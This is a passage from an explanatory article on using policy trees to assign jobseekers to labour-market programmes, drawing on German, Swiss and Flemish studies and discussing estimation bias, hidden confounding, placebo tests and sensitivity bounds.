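Even with four questions, the tree loses more than half of the gain. The most likely explanation is that a few questions cannot capture the many small differences in how the German programmes affected people. The effects were similar for most men, but for women they varied with age, marital status, region and the local job market. In Flanders, by contrast, the people who gained most were a small group well described by age, birthplace and language.

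The German depth-4 tree first splits people by whether they earned more than €1,044 in the previous year from work covered by social insurance. It assigns no programme to men who earned less, and splits women who earned less again by their occupation and the local labour market. No man gets placement services, although these had the largest average effect for men, because the limited places appear to help women more. The tree also favours people in western Germany and in regions with good job markets. Goller and colleagues warn that this could widen the gap between east and west.

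### Wage subsidies in Switzerland

In Switzerland, the best short tree under realistic limits gained almost nothing. *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* (Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues, 2025) used records of people who became unemployed between January 2014 and June 2015. It analysed permanent residents, including Swiss citizens, separately from people with temporary permits, who had shorter work histories in Switzerland.

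The main outcome for comparing rules was months in employment during the third year after a programme began. For permanent residents, a temporary wage subsidy added 0.74 months on average, while basic courses, such as training in job applications, reduced employment by 0.13 months. Neither language and computer courses nor employment programmes, which place people in unpaid work outside the regular labour market, had a detectable effect. For temporary residents, all four programme types had positive average effects, from 0.37 to 0.98 months, and the subsidy again had the largest effect.

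| Rule | Permanent residents, months employed | Temporary residents, months employed |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 9.04 | 7.99 |
| Lottery | 9.02 | 7.99 |
| **No limits on places** | | |
| Best-score rule | 9.52 | 8.59 |
| Depth-2 or depth-3 tree | 9.52 | 8.59 |
| **Existing places** | | |
| Best-score rule | 9.15 | 8.08 |
| Depth-2 tree | 9.06 | 7.92 |
| Depth-3 tree | 9.07 | 7.95 |
| Depth-4 tree | 9.06 | 7.92 |
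| Depth-4 tree with three further questions | 9.09 | 7.96 |
| **Depth-3 tree with more subsidies** | | |
| Up to twice as many | 9.24 | 8.22 |
| Up to three times as many | 9.39 | 8.46 |

With existing places, the depth-3 tree gains 0.03 months for permanent residents, which is less than a day. The best-score rule gains 0.11 months, so the tree achieves about a quarter of that gain. For temporary residents, every tree in the table does worse than the caseworkers.

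Making the trees deeper or letting them use more characteristics hardly improves the result. The deepest tree can have 128 end groups, far too many to read easily, and still reaches only 9.09 months for permanent residents. When Mascolo and colleagues let the trees split on more characteristics, including language skills and canton of residence, the depth-3 tree's result rose from 9.07 to 9.08 months.

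The depth-3 tree also changes how many people enter a programme. The caseworkers put 57% of permanent residents in one, while the tree puts in only 33% and assigns nobody to basic courses. The tree therefore achieves about the same employment with far fewer places, a saving that the table does not include. It leaves 69% of temporary residents without a programme, compared with 40% under the caseworkers. All the programmes helped this group on average, so the unused places may explain why the tree does worse for them.

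Some of the best-score rule's measured advantage over short trees may come from extra programme places. The limits on programme shares applied only to the records used to fit the rules, so shares could exceed them in the records used for evaluation. The best-score rule put 11% of permanent residents in training courses, compared with 6% under caseworkers, and gave out slightly more wage subsidies.

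Older Swiss data show more room to improve assignment to at least one programme. Using records from 2003, Knaus estimated that a language course added 3.6 months of employment over 31 months for Swiss citizens but only 0.7 months for foreigners, who made up two-thirds of participants. The people caseworkers chose for these courses gained about 1.5 months less from them than the average unemployed person would have.

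### Why simulated gains flatter the rule

A rule that picks the highest estimate tends to pick estimates that are too high. Suppose a course has no effect on anyone, but the estimated effect for each person contains a random error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The best-score rule sends a person on the course whenever the estimate is positive. If an analyst then uses the same estimates to evaluate the rule, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the average gain appears to be

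E[max(0, error)] = σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

With a standard deviation of 20 days, the rule would appear to gain eight days per person, although the true gain is zero.

The German estimates of individual effects have errors of about this size. Goller and colleagues report results for each of the three programmes, separately for men and women. In five of these six cases, the standard deviation of the estimated effects is smaller than their average standard error. Either the standard errors are too large, or much of the apparent variation between people is noise. The eight days show how large such a bias can be compared with a gain of seven days, but they do not estimate the bias in the German study, because the programmes have real average effects.

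One remedy is to move people only when the estimated gain is statistically significant. In Flanders, with no limits on places, this rule reduced the share on the short course from 97% to 58% and average employment from 19.4 to 18.8 months. This remedy is only partial, because estimates that pass the test are still more likely to be too high than too low.

A tree is less exposed to errors in individual estimates because it averages over everyone in an end group. But the search compares a vast number of trees and keeps the one with the highest total, so that total is still likely to be too high. The best-score rule's total is usually overestimated by more, because the rule can respond to the error in every person's estimate. The measured loss from using a readable tree instead is then too large, because it includes gains that the best-score rule would not deliver in practice.

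### Testing a tree on new records

The usual safeguard is to evaluate a tree only on records set aside beforehand, as Bodory and colleagues did with the Oregon data. Mascolo and colleagues did the same, but Cockx and colleagues describe no such test for the Flemish rules. This may partly explain why the Flemish and Swiss results differ.

The records set aside also allow an ordinary significance test. For each person i, take the score for the programme the tree assigns and subtract the score for the programme under a comparison rule:

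Dᵢ = Γᵢ(tree's programme) − Γᵢ(comparison programme)

The average of Dᵢ estimates how much better the tree is, and its standard error is about s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of Dᵢ and m is the number of people set aside. People who get the same programme under both rules have Dᵢ = 0.

Such tests need a lot of data when few people took the programme. Suppose 2% of clients took a course, as in Flanders, and months in work typically differ from the prediction by ten. Each client's score for the course then has a standard deviation of about 10/√0.02, or 71 months. If the tree sends 6% of 10,000 people on the course and the comparison rule sends nobody, the standard error is about 0.17 months. The 95% interval extends a third of a month either way, so the test could easily miss a gain of 0.3 months.

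Predicted outcomes are less noisy than doubly robust scores, but they make the test less independent. If the same forest supplies the predictions for fitting the tree and for testing it, any mistake in the forest affects both. For example, if the forest overestimates the effect of a course on older immigrants, the tree will assign them to it and the test result will include the imaginary benefit, even though the tree was not fitted on the people in the test. To avoid this, the analyst can fit separate models for the evaluation.

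Fresh records cannot repair a failure of unconfoundedness, because anything that caseworkers relied on and never recorded distorts the records set aside as well.

Random error also matters when gains are small. Mascolo and colleagues report no standard errors for the values of their rules. The subsidy's average effect on permanent residents is far easier to estimate than those values, yet its standard error is 0.06 months, twice the depth-3 tree's advantage over the caseworkers.

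### One programme for everyone

Another useful test compares a personalised rule with sending everyone to the programme that works best on average. If the two have the same value, the gain comes from choosing a better programme, and assigning people to different programmes adds nothing.

In Switzerland, the depth-2 and depth-3 trees without limits assign everyone to the wage subsidy. The best-score rule makes exceptions for 0.3% of permanent residents and 4% of temporary residents, but its value is the same to two decimal places. The entire gain of about half a month comes from the subsidy. Bearth and colleagues, who also used Swiss records, found that one programme for everyone nearly matched their tree.

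The Flemish figures lead to the same conclusion. Cockx and colleagues estimate that people would average 19.4 months of employment both if everyone took the short course and under the best-score rule without limits.

In Germany, sorting people seems to matter more. The average is 171 days in employment under the caseworkers and 222 under the best-score rule without limits. The estimates for men and women, weighted by their numbers, imply an average of about 211 days if everyone received placement services, so about three-quarters of the gain comes from giving everyone the same programme. The other 11 or 12 days come from choosing a programme for each person, though some of them probably result from picking estimates that are too high.

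Few offices could afford to give everyone the best programme, and doing so could change the labour market. Mascolo and colleagues recommend expanding wage subsidies gradually and checking that firms do not use them to get cheap labour. When places are limited, a lottery or a simple priority rule is a more realistic comparison. The one-programme test is still useful because it shows whether an office should focus on sorting clients or on changing what it offers them.

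### Different trees with nearly the same value

Single decision trees are unstable. A different first split is likely to change everything below it, as Cockx and colleagues explain for the trees inside a causal forest. A forest averages out this instability, but an office that wants a readable rule has to choose one tree.

Even with full search, a small change in the data can change which tree wins. Suppose the man from the warehouse in the earlier example scores 44 months with the course and 10 without it, and a tree that sends him on the course beats one that doesn't by a total of 20 months. Removing his record would reduce the first tree's lead by 34 months and put the second tree ahead.

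The two Flemish trees show what this can mean for a client. For a 30-year-old born in Romania who knows a little Dutch and has worked in Belgium for five of the last 24 months, the depth-3 tree assigns short vocational training and the depth-4 tree assigns long vocational training. If the same person were 28, the depth-3 tree would assign no programme and the depth-4 tree would assign long training. Both trees come from the same data, so the extra question caused the difference here, but the example shows how differently two trees of similar value can treat the same person.

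The Swiss trees vary similarly. With the original list of permitted questions, the depth-2 tree for permanent residents assigned 6.6% of people to training courses and nobody to employment programmes. With the longer list, the tree assigned 3.6% to employment programmes and nobody to training courses. Average employment was 9.06 months under one tree and 9.07 under the other.

An analyst can measure this instability by drawing many random subsets of the records, fitting a tree to each, and counting how often each person gets the same programme. If the value barely changes but many assignments do, the data are not enough to establish which tree is best. The office may still choose one, perhaps because its questions are easier to justify, but it should not tell a client that 28.2 has been shown to be the right age limit.

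## Unconfoundedness: when past assignments mislead

The gains in the Flemish, German and Swiss simulations are real only if unconfoundedness holds. For programmes numbered 0 to K, where D is the programme a person received and X stands for the recorded characteristics, the assumption is

(Y(0), Y(1), …, Y(K)) ⊥ D | X

The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "among people with the same".

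Unconfoundedness can hold when caseworkers assign clients to programmes based on anything they notice, as long as the records capture it or it has no bearing on the client's future work. The assumption fails if they act on something that affects the client's future work but leave it out of the file.

Overlap means that some clients with the same record received different programmes. Some factor outside the record must have led to the difference, and unconfoundedness requires that factor to be unrelated to how the clients would fare in each programme. A course that happened to be full that week meets this condition, but a caseworker's hunch about who would make good use of a place meets it only if the hunch is unrelated to how clients would fare.

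### A clear tree built on a false gain

Take one group of clients with identical records. Half of them are motivated, which the caseworkers can see and the file does not show.

| | Motivated half | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| Months in work without training | 16 | 8 |
| Months in work with training | 15 | 7 |
| Share whom caseworkers train | 80% | 20% |

Training costs everyone a month of work. But four-fifths of the trained clients are motivated, against one-fifth of the untrained, so the averages in the data are

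trained: 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 7 = 13.4 months

untrained: 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 8 = 9.6 months

Training appears to add 3.8 months. This estimate is off by 4.8 months, which is the eight-month difference between motivated and other clients multiplied by the 0.6 gap between their chances of training.

A policy tree fitted to these data sends the whole group on the course. The office expects an average of 13.4 months but gets 11, which is lower than the 11.5 under the caseworkers and the 12 it would have been with no training. On paper, this end group looks the same as a correct one, with a couple of questions about past work and schooling leading to the word "training".

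Double robustness does not help, because the error comes from what both of its models leave out, not from a mistake in either one. The outcome model correctly predicts 13.4 months for trained people of this type and 9.6 for untrained ones, and the propensity score is correctly 0.5.

Collecting more data narrows the confidence interval but does not remove the bias, so the analyst becomes more confident in a wrong estimate. If people differ only in motivation, the 95% interval for the gain is about 3.4 to 4.2 months with a sample of 1,000, and 3.76 to 3.84 months with 100,000.

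The bias can also make a helpful course look harmful. Suppose the course adds a month for everyone, but caseworkers give it mostly to people who are struggling, training 20% of the motivated and 80% of the rest. The course then appears to take away 3.8 months, and the tree doesn't assign it to people who would have benefited.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that when unconfoundedness fails, the records no longer determine a rule's value. An analyst can still calculate limits on that value by assuming how strong the hidden selection is, or can look for accidental variation in how people were assigned and use that instead.

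### How caseworkers and clients break the assumption

Caseworkers learn things in interviews that the forms don't cover. The Swiss records from 2014 and 2015 measure health only by degree of disability and by illness during earlier spells of unemployment, so a client whose back began to hurt last month looks healthy in them. Mascolo and colleagues accept that personality, social networks and attitude are also missing. The 2003 Swiss data used in *Heterogeneous Employment Effects of Job Search Programmes* (Knaus, Lechner and Strittmatter, 2017) do include the caseworker's rating of each client's employability as low, medium or high. That helps, but about three-quarters of clients were rated medium, and a caseworker can surely see differences in employability among some of them.

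Clients also influence which programmes they enter. *Sensitivity of Matching-Based Program Evaluations to the Availability of Control Variables* (Lechner and Wunsch, 2011 working paper, published in a journal in 2013) reports that jobseekers in Germany around 2000 had to apply for a place even when the caseworker had suggested the programme. Time in training also did not use up their entitlement to unemployment benefit, which presumably appealed most to people who expected a long search. From 2003, German caseworkers handed out vouchers for longer training and left clients to find a course themselves. People who find a course probably differ from people who let the voucher lapse.

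Whether someone receives a wage subsidy also depends on an employer's decision to hire them. The Swiss temporary wage subsidy goes to people who accept a temporary job that pays less than their unemployment benefit, so every recipient had a job offer and many non-recipients did not. Cockx and colleagues left on-the-job training out of their Flemish study because its participants had already found a job. Caliendo, Mahlstedt and Mitnik (2017), in *Unobservable, but Unimportant?*, report similar doubts about studies of German wage subsidies. One study that used a cut-off in the rules, instead of comparing people with similar records, found no significant effect on how quickly people found jobs.

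This matters for the Swiss trees because their most striking result, assigning everyone to the wage subsidy when places were unlimited, concerns the programme for which unconfoundedness is hardest to believe. The advantage of having an offer may fade by the third year, the period used for the trees, but this cannot be established from the records.

### People who find work before the course starts

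Timing can create a false effect even if caseworkers choose at random. Suppose 100 clients with identical records are followed for 24 months, and the only course starts in month three. Twenty of them find work before then and work for 22 months. Half of the other 80 take the course, and all 80 work for 12 months whether they take it or not. The trained clients average 12 months. The untrained group averages 15.3 because it includes the 20 who found work early, so the course appears to reduce time in work by 3.3 months when it has no effect.

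The usual fix is to give each untrained client a simulated start date, modelled on participants' start dates, and to drop anyone already in work by then. In the example, this removes the 20 early leavers, so the false loss disappears. Knaus and colleagues drew the dates at random from the distribution of participants' start dates. Mascolo and colleagues predicted them from recorded characteristics, and dropped 2.9% of permanent residents and 4.6% of temporary residents as a result.

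Mascolo and colleagues also estimated the effects without simulated dates, by counting employment from the start of unemployment. The effect of the wage subsidy on permanent residents' employment in the third year fell from 0.74 to 0.38 months. The effect of employment programmes went from +0.18, which was indistinguishable from zero, to a significant −0.38. They regard the two sets of results as qualitatively similar, and the periods covered are not quite the same, but a tree that assigns people to either an employment programme or nothing could easily assign them differently depending on which estimates it used.

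Simulated dates only partly fix the problem, because untrained clients may still be more likely to find work soon after the date. The "no programme" group can also include people who joined a programme later. In Flanders, it covered people who entered no programme in their first nine months of unemployment, and about a quarter of them entered one between months 10 and 30.

### Local practice and badly timed controls

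Participation in a programme can depend more on where people live than on how caseworkers rate their employability. In the data of Knaus and colleagues, 89% of participants in job-search courses belonged to German-speaking employment offices, compared with 67% of non-participants. The employability ratings of the two groups differed by at most three percentage points. If jobs are easier to find in German-speaking areas, a comparison that doesn't adjust for region will make the courses look more effective than they are.

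Recording the office and the local unemployment rate largely deals with this. But if an office hardly ever uses a course, adjusting for the office leaves few people to compare. Differences in the number of course places between otherwise similar offices can be useful, because they affect who gets trained for reasons unrelated to the client.

Adding a control variable can hide a programme's effect if the programme changed that variable. Suppose people who speak no Dutch work six months, people who speak some Dutch work 12, and a language course moves everyone who takes it from the first level to the second. An analyst who compares trained and untrained people with the same level of Dutch after the course will find that both groups work 12 months. The course added six months of work, but the comparison shows no effect. Knaus and colleagues therefore list as a separate assumption that the programme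 did not change the control variables.

The Flemish and Swiss studies guard against this by measuring their controls at the start of unemployment. But Flemish programmes could begin up to nine months later, so the controls leave out how the client's search was going, which the caseworker had seen by then.

### The case for rich administrative records

Economists who rely on unconfoundedness answer these objections by arguing that modern registers contain most of what caseworkers know, and that a long work history reveals much of the rest, because someone who is unmotivated or often ill will usually have gaps in employment.

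Lechner and Wunsch tested which records matter, using people in West Germany who became unemployed between 2000 and 2002. Their method had four steps:

1. Estimate how recorded characteristics affected the chance of entering job-search assistance or a short training programme.
2. Set the real participants aside and use those chances to label some of the non-participants as if they had taken part.
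3. Estimate the "effect" of the label. The true effect is zero because nobody with a label received anything, so any estimated effect is bias.
4. Repeat this 500 times with different sets of control variables.

Leaving out health or the characteristics of the last employer caused considerable bias. Detailed work histories and information on job search and the region also mattered.

The exercise compares the recorded variables with one another, but it cannot show that the full set is enough. The labels depend only on recorded characteristics, so unconfoundedness holds by construction, and the simulation cannot include an unrecorded trait like the motivation in the example above.

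Its results also count against some of the studies that cite it. Mascolo and colleagues cite it when they argue that the remaining bias should be small, but their records have no details of the last employer, such as its size or staff turnover, and little about health, the two kinds of information that Lechner and Wunsch single out.

The Flemish file records sickness absences but not past earnings or work abroad. About 30% of the people in it appear to have worked for less than a year out of the last two, and 13% appear not to have worked at all, but some of them were working in another country. The depth-3 tree uses months of work in Belgium to choose a course for immigrants from Eastern EU countries. The work histories are therefore least complete for the people the tree gives highest priority for training. Cockx and colleagues argue that foreign experience is worth less in the Belgian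 labour market, and that age and education can partly stand in for it.

### Do personality and attitudes matter?

Caliendo and colleagues linked German records to interviews with people who became unemployed in 2007 and 2008. The interviews covered things that registers usually miss: personality, social networks, life satisfaction and whether people expected to join a programme. The study compared 4,934 non-participants with 1,803 people in short training, 783 in long training and 542 on wage subsidies.

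People who expected to join a programme were more likely to do so, as were people who were less satisfied with their lives. After matching on the usual records, participants and non-participants still differed in both respects. But also controlling for the survey answers barely changed the estimated average effects on employment and earnings. Among people with the same work history, the survey answers apparently add little to predictions of future work.

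That is the best evidence in favour of rich registers, and it makes the motivated-client example look extreme. If motivation made a difference of eight months between people with the same work history, measures such as personality and life satisfaction would probably have captured part of it. But Caliendo and colleagues caution that their comparison does not test unconfoundedness. It cannot show whether traits that the survey did not measure matter, such as those a caseworker noticed when meeting the client.

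It also concerns the average effect on participants, which requires a weaker assumption than a policy tree does. Estimating that average only requires non-participants whose outcomes show how participants would have fared without the programme. A tree may assign non-participants to the programme, so learning one also requires participants whose outcomes show how non-participants would have fared with it.

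Good caseworkers can break the second condition without breaking the first. Suppose everyone in a group would work ten months without training, and training would add four months for half of them and subtract six for the other half. The caseworkers can tell the two halves apart fairly well, and train 80% of the first and 20% of the second. The trained average 12 months and the untrained ten. The estimated gain of two months is correct for the people who were trained, but training the whole group would reduce employment by a month on average compared with training no one. A tree that trains everyone would cut average employment from 11 months under the caseworkers to nine, because it would drop the selection that produced the positive estimate.

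### What a placebo test can detect

In a placebo test, the analyst looks for an effect where there cannot be one. The analyst takes people who were also unemployed some years earlier and pretends that their later programme began then. A course in 2014 cannot have changed employment in 2011, so if it seems to have done so, the participants must already have differed from other people.

Mascolo and colleagues ran such a test on 14,662 people who had also become unemployed between 2010 and 2012. None of the four placebo effects was statistically significant. The intervals below are calculated from their reported standard errors, and both columns are in months in work over one year.

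| Programme | Placebo effect (95% interval) | Estimated effect in the third year, permanent residents |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary wage subsidy | −0.01 (−0.25 to 0.23) | +0.74 |
| Basic courses | +0.15 (−0.20 to 0.50) | −0.13 |
| Training courses | −0.17 (−0.68 to 0.34) | −0.01 |
| Employment programmes | +0.27 (−0.12 to 0.66) | +0.18 |

Mascolo and colleagues compare the placebo effects with the real first-year effects, which are much larger losses of 0.64 to 1.68 months, mostly from lock-in. But they fitted the trees to third-year employment. For every programme except the wage subsidy, the test could have missed a bias larger than the third-year effect. The tree's advantage over the caseworkers, 0.03 months, is far too small for a test like this to support.

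The result for the wage subsidy is more reassuring, since a bias of 0.74 months lies well outside the interval. However, the test can detect only differences that already existed during the earlier spell. A job offer in 2014, a recent illness or a new baby would not show up in employment three years before. The test also requires an earlier spell of unemployment, so it leaves out most people who have just arrived in a country.

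The placebo test also cannot detect whether caseworkers choose the clients with the most to gain. In the last example, everyone works ten months without training, so participants and non-participants would have looked the same in any earlier period, and the placebo effect would be zero.

Placebo tests are worth running because they sometimes fail. Cockx and colleagues dropped intensive counselling, which 5% of the newly unemployed had entered, after a placebo test suggested selection bias. They excluded other programmes because these were too small, lasted too long or had too few comparable non-participants. The three that remained accounted for only about a fifth of the people who had entered any programme. A tree that excludes intensive counselling cannot assign it to anyone, including clients who would do best with it.

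### A correct average and a wrong tree

Studies usually report placebo effects for the whole sample. But a tree depends on differences between groups, and biases that cancel out in the average can create such differences. Suppose half the clients in the motivated-client example are young and half are older. Everyone still loses a month through training. Caseworkers favour motivated clients in the young group and struggling clients in the older group.

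| | Share of motivated trained | Share of others trained | True effect | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 20% | −1 | +3.8 |
| Old | 20% | 80% | −1 | −5.8 |
| **Average** | | | **−1** | **−1** |

The estimated average effect is exactly right, and a placebo test on the whole population would find no bias, yet a tree would still split by age and send all young clients on a harmful course. The split only reflects caseworkers' habits, though it could be mistaken for a finding about how age changes the effect of training. If the bias had been the same for everyone, it would not have changed the ranking of clients, and scarce places would still have gone to the people who gain most.

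A better check is to run the placebo test separately within each end group of the tree. In this example, it would show a gap of 4.8 months in each group, in opposite directions. But each group has fewer people than the full sample, so the estimates are less precise. With eight equal end groups, the Swiss standard errors would be almost three times as large, and the interval for the wage subsidy would extend about two-thirds of a month on either side of the estimate.

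### Comparisons with experiments

The most direct check is whether observational methods can reproduce the result of an experiment. The economist Robert LaLonde tried this in 1986 with the National Supported Work programme, which had given disadvantaged Americans temporary jobs in the 1970s. He replaced the experiment's control group with people from national surveys and found that the standard methods of the time could not reliably reproduce the experimental result.

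Most later studies use a subset of the men in his data. In the experiment, the programme raised their 1978 earnings by about $1,800. A plain comparison with men from two national surveys suggests that it lowered them by about $8,500 or $15,200, depending on the survey, because the men in the surveys were much better off to begin with.

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba came close to the experimental figure by matching on the propensity score. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd showed in 2005 that this success depended heavily on the choice of sample and control variables. In 2024 Guido Imbens and Yiqing Xu reanalysed the data and found that modern methods largely agree where the groups overlap. They warned that this agreement does not make the estimates causal; methods that share a false assumption can produce the same wrong answer.

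Lechner and Wunsch think such comparisons reveal little about European studies. Many of the experiments were small or unrepresentative, and the surveys lacked the detailed histories found in European registers. This is a fair objection, but there were no experimental benchmarks for European programmes when they wrote, so estimates based on the registers had not been tested against experiments.

The GAIN test in California gave much better results, but the hidden factor there was only a person's county. There is less reason to think recorded characteristics could replace a caseworker's impression of a client.

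### Overlap and the people a tree never learned from

Good overlap does not protect against hidden selection. In the motivated-client example, caseworkers trained exactly half of the group, so overlap was excellent, but the estimate was still wrong.

Analysts usually deal with poor overlap by trimming, that is, dropping people who have no counterparts in some programme. Mascolo and colleagues kept only people whose estimated chance of each programme fell within a range found in all the programme groups. This removed 5% of permanent residents and 12% of temporary residents. When they ignored the most extreme values in each group before setting the range, they lost 38% of the permanent residents. The average effect of the wage subsidy hardly changed, from 0.74 to 0.73 months, so they kept the larger sample. The 38% loss is still a concern for the tree, because it suggests that more than a third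 of permanent residents probably had only a handful of counterparts in at least one programme.

The people whom the milder rule removed differed from those who stayed in the sample. Among permanent residents, they had earned an average of 379,000 francs over the previous five years, compared with 277,000 for those who stayed. They also spoke the local language less well and had spent twice as many months on wage subsidies. All three differences exceed the level that Mascolo and colleagues call large elsewhere in the study, although they see no substantial differences here. Their conclusion is reasonable for average effects, since removing 5% of a sample rarely changes its make-up much.

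A tree, by contrast, assigns everyone who walks into the office. A well-paid engineer who speaks little German may belong to a type that trimming removed. A tree that splits on, say, past earnings and education would place the engineer in an end group with people who fall on the same side of each split but speak German well, and assign the programme that worked best for them. The printed tree doesn't show that this assignment is a guess. To catch such cases, an office would have to calculate each new client's propensity scores and refer anyone outside the range kept after trimming to a caseworker.

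Sometimes a whole programme lacks overlap. Almost everyone who took Dutch language training in Flanders was a foreigner who spoke little Dutch, and too few similar people had gone without it. Cockx and colleagues had to exclude the training, so their tree cannot assign a language course to the immigrants it selects for help.

Recording more about each client makes unconfoundedness more plausible but overlap harder to achieve, as Mascolo and colleagues acknowledge. In the extreme case, caseworkers follow a strict rule and the file contains everything the rule uses. Unconfoundedness then holds, but every propensity score is zero or one, so no clients with the same recorded characteristics went to different programmes. An office that assigned all its clients by a published tree would produce data like this.

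## Rules that allow for hidden confounding

If an analyst assumes that hidden information changed people's chances of being assigned to each programme by no more than a certain factor, they can use the records to estimate a range for how well a new rule would work. A cautious planner then looks for a rule that does well even at the low end of its range.

### How strong the hidden selection may be

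Much of this work uses the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. Let e(x) be the propensity score that an analyst can estimate from the records, and e(x, u) the true chance of the programme for someone who also has unrecorded traits u. The odds of a programme are the chance of getting it divided by the chance of not getting it. The model assumes that the true odds differ from the recorded odds by at most a factor Λ (capital lambda), the sensitivity parameter:

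1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ

If Λ is 1, unrecorded traits made no difference to who was assigned, and unconfoundedness holds. In the motivated-client example, caseworkers trained half of the group, so the recorded odds are 1. Motivated clients had an 80% chance of training (odds of 4), and the others had a 20% chance (odds of 1/4). Both differ from the recorded odds by a factor of 4, so Λ is 4.

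For a rare programme, the same Λ allows a much smaller gap in percentage points. If 2% of similar clients take a course, a Λ of 4 allows their true chances to range from 0.5% to 7.5%.

No value of Λ is large enough if a hidden condition rules a programme out completely. For example, clients without a job offer had no chance of getting the Swiss wage subsidy. Their true odds were zero, so the ratio of the recorded odds to the true odds was infinite, and the model cannot handle that programme.

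### Bounds for the motivated clients

Of the trained clients, 80% worked 15 months and 20% worked seven, but the records do not show how the untrained clients would have done with training. Under unconfoundedness, they would have had the same mix of outcomes. With a Λ of 4, any kind of client may be between a quarter and four times as common among the untrained as among the trained.

In the worst case for training, the seven-month clients make up 80% of the untrained instead of 20%:

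untrained clients, if trained: 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 15 = 8.6 months

everyone, if trained: ½ × 13.4 + ½ × 8.6 = 11 months

The best case for no training follows in the same way. A fifth of the untrained worked 16 months and the rest worked eight, so the 16-month clients may make up as much as 80% of the trained:

trained clients, if untrained: 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 8 = 14.4 months

everyone, if untrained: ½ × 9.6 + ½ × 14.4 = 12 months

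The lowest possible effect of training is therefore 11 − 12 = −1 month, which is the true effect. The highest possible effect is +5 months. It occurs if the seven-month clients make up only 5% of the untrained and the 16-month clients only 5% of the trained, because all clients together would then average 14 months with training and nine without.

For values of Λ up to 4, the interval in this example runs from 5.4 − 1.6Λ to 5.4 − 1.6/Λ.

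| Λ | Lowest possible effect | Highest possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.8 | +3.8 |
| 2 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| 3 | +0.6 | +4.9 |
| 4 | −1.0 | +5.0 |

The lower limit reaches zero when Λ is 5.4/1.6, or about 3.4. Above that value, an analyst can no longer rule out that training does harm.

Jin and colleagues give the general formula for outcomes that can take many values. It finds the worst case by taking the share 1/(1 + Λ) of people in the programme with the lowest outcomes, multiplying their weight by Λ, and dividing the weight of the rest by Λ. They prove that these bounds are sharp: some pattern of hidden selection fits both the records and the chosen Λ and produces exactly the worst case.

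### Three aims for a cautious planner

With an interval from −1 to +5, whether to train the group depends on what the planner wants to protect against. Jin and colleagues work out the rule for three aims.

A planner who maximises worst-case welfare picks the programme whose lowest possible average outcome is highest. One who maximises worst-case improvement uses a programme only if its lowest possible effect, compared with no programme, is positive. One who minimises worst-case regret limits the most that could be lost by choosing wrongly. Training the group could lose one month and leaving it untrained could lose five, so this planner trains five in six clients, chosen at random. The largest possible loss is then 5/6 of a month, whether training helps or harms.

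| Aim, with Λ = 4 | Comparison | Decision | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rule, which assumes Λ = 1 | 13.4 with training, 9.6 without | Train everyone | 11.0 |
| Best worst-case welfare | at least 11 with, at least 9 without | Train everyone | 11.0 |
| Best worst-case improvement | at least 11 with, at most 12 without | Train nobody | 12.0 |
| Least worst-case regret | could lose 1 with, 5 without | Train five in six by lottery | 11.2 |

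If a lottery is out of the question, the regret rule also trains everyone, because the possible gain exceeds the possible loss.

Only the worst-case improvement rule avoids the harmful course here. The welfare rule compares the lowest possible average with training to the lowest possible average without it, which does not show whether training helps. It would train this group however large Λ is. Even if all the untrained clients would have worked just seven months after the course, the average with training would be 10.2 months, while the lowest possible average without training is about nine.

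The improvement rule looks good in this example because the course is harmful. In the reverse case from the previous section, the course added a month for everyone, but caseworkers gave it mostly to people who were struggling. The same arithmetic gives an interval from −5 to +1. The improvement rule again trains nobody, and each client misses out on a month of work.

### Improving on the rule already in force

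An office usually already has a way of assigning people to programmes. In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) aim to learn rules that do no worse than current practice as long as hidden confounding stays within an assumed limit, and that do better where the data support it. They illustrate the danger of hidden confounding with hormone replacement therapy. An observational study suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%, but a parallel clinical trial had to stop its hormone arm early because the incidence of heart disease was dangerously high.

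Jin and colleagues derive the best rule for this aim. Let the effect for people of type x lie between τ⁻(x) and τ⁺(x). The rule that maximises worst-case improvement over a baseline then

- assigns the programme if τ⁻(x) is zero or more,
- withholds it if τ⁺(x) is zero or less,
- keeps the baseline decision if the interval contains zero.

This prevents a new rule from making things worse on weak evidence, but it does not fix mistakes in the baseline rule. If the baseline already trains the motivated-client group, the group stays in training because the interval runs from −1 to +5, and everyone in it continues to lose a month.

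The result also assumes that the rule can treat every recorded type separately, which a short tree cannot do. Suppose half of an end group has an effect between +3 and +5, the other half between −1 and +5, and the baseline trains neither. Training both halves gains at least (3 − 1)/2 = 1 month on average, so the tree trains both, although the evidence for the second half is inconclusive. If the baseline is one of the permitted trees and Λ is large enough, the best tree cannot do worse than the baseline on average, apart from sampling error, but some types may still do worse.

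Caseworkers' current practice does not fit this framework, because it isn't a function of the recorded characteristics. For such cases, Jin and colleagues allow a rule to let people choose as they do now, as well as to require or forbid a programme. Researchers had already tried this option in an energy-saving trial. In an employment office, it would leave the decision to the client and the caseworker.

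The third option has a large advantage, because its average outcome is already in the records. In the motivated-client example, it is 11.5 months. Compulsory training guarantees only 11 months and a ban on training only 9, so the worst-case welfare rule now leaves the group alone. In general, the rule requires or bans training only where the worst case from doing so is better than the current average outcome. The comparison assumes that clients and caseworkers would keep choosing in the same way once the rule was in force.

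### Tighter bounds and less caution

The method of Kallus and Zhou is more cautious than its own assumptions require. Its worst case can shift weight between people of different recorded types, as long as the weights balance over the whole population. Suppose there are two equally common types of client, and half of each took training. All the trained clients of one type worked 15 months, and all those of the other worked five. Outcomes don't vary within a type, so the average with training must be ten months under the sensitivity model. With a Λ of 4, balancing the weights only over the whole population allows an average as low as 8.1 months, because the worst case can count the second type more heavily than its known share. Jin and colleagues require the weights to balance within each type, which prevents this.

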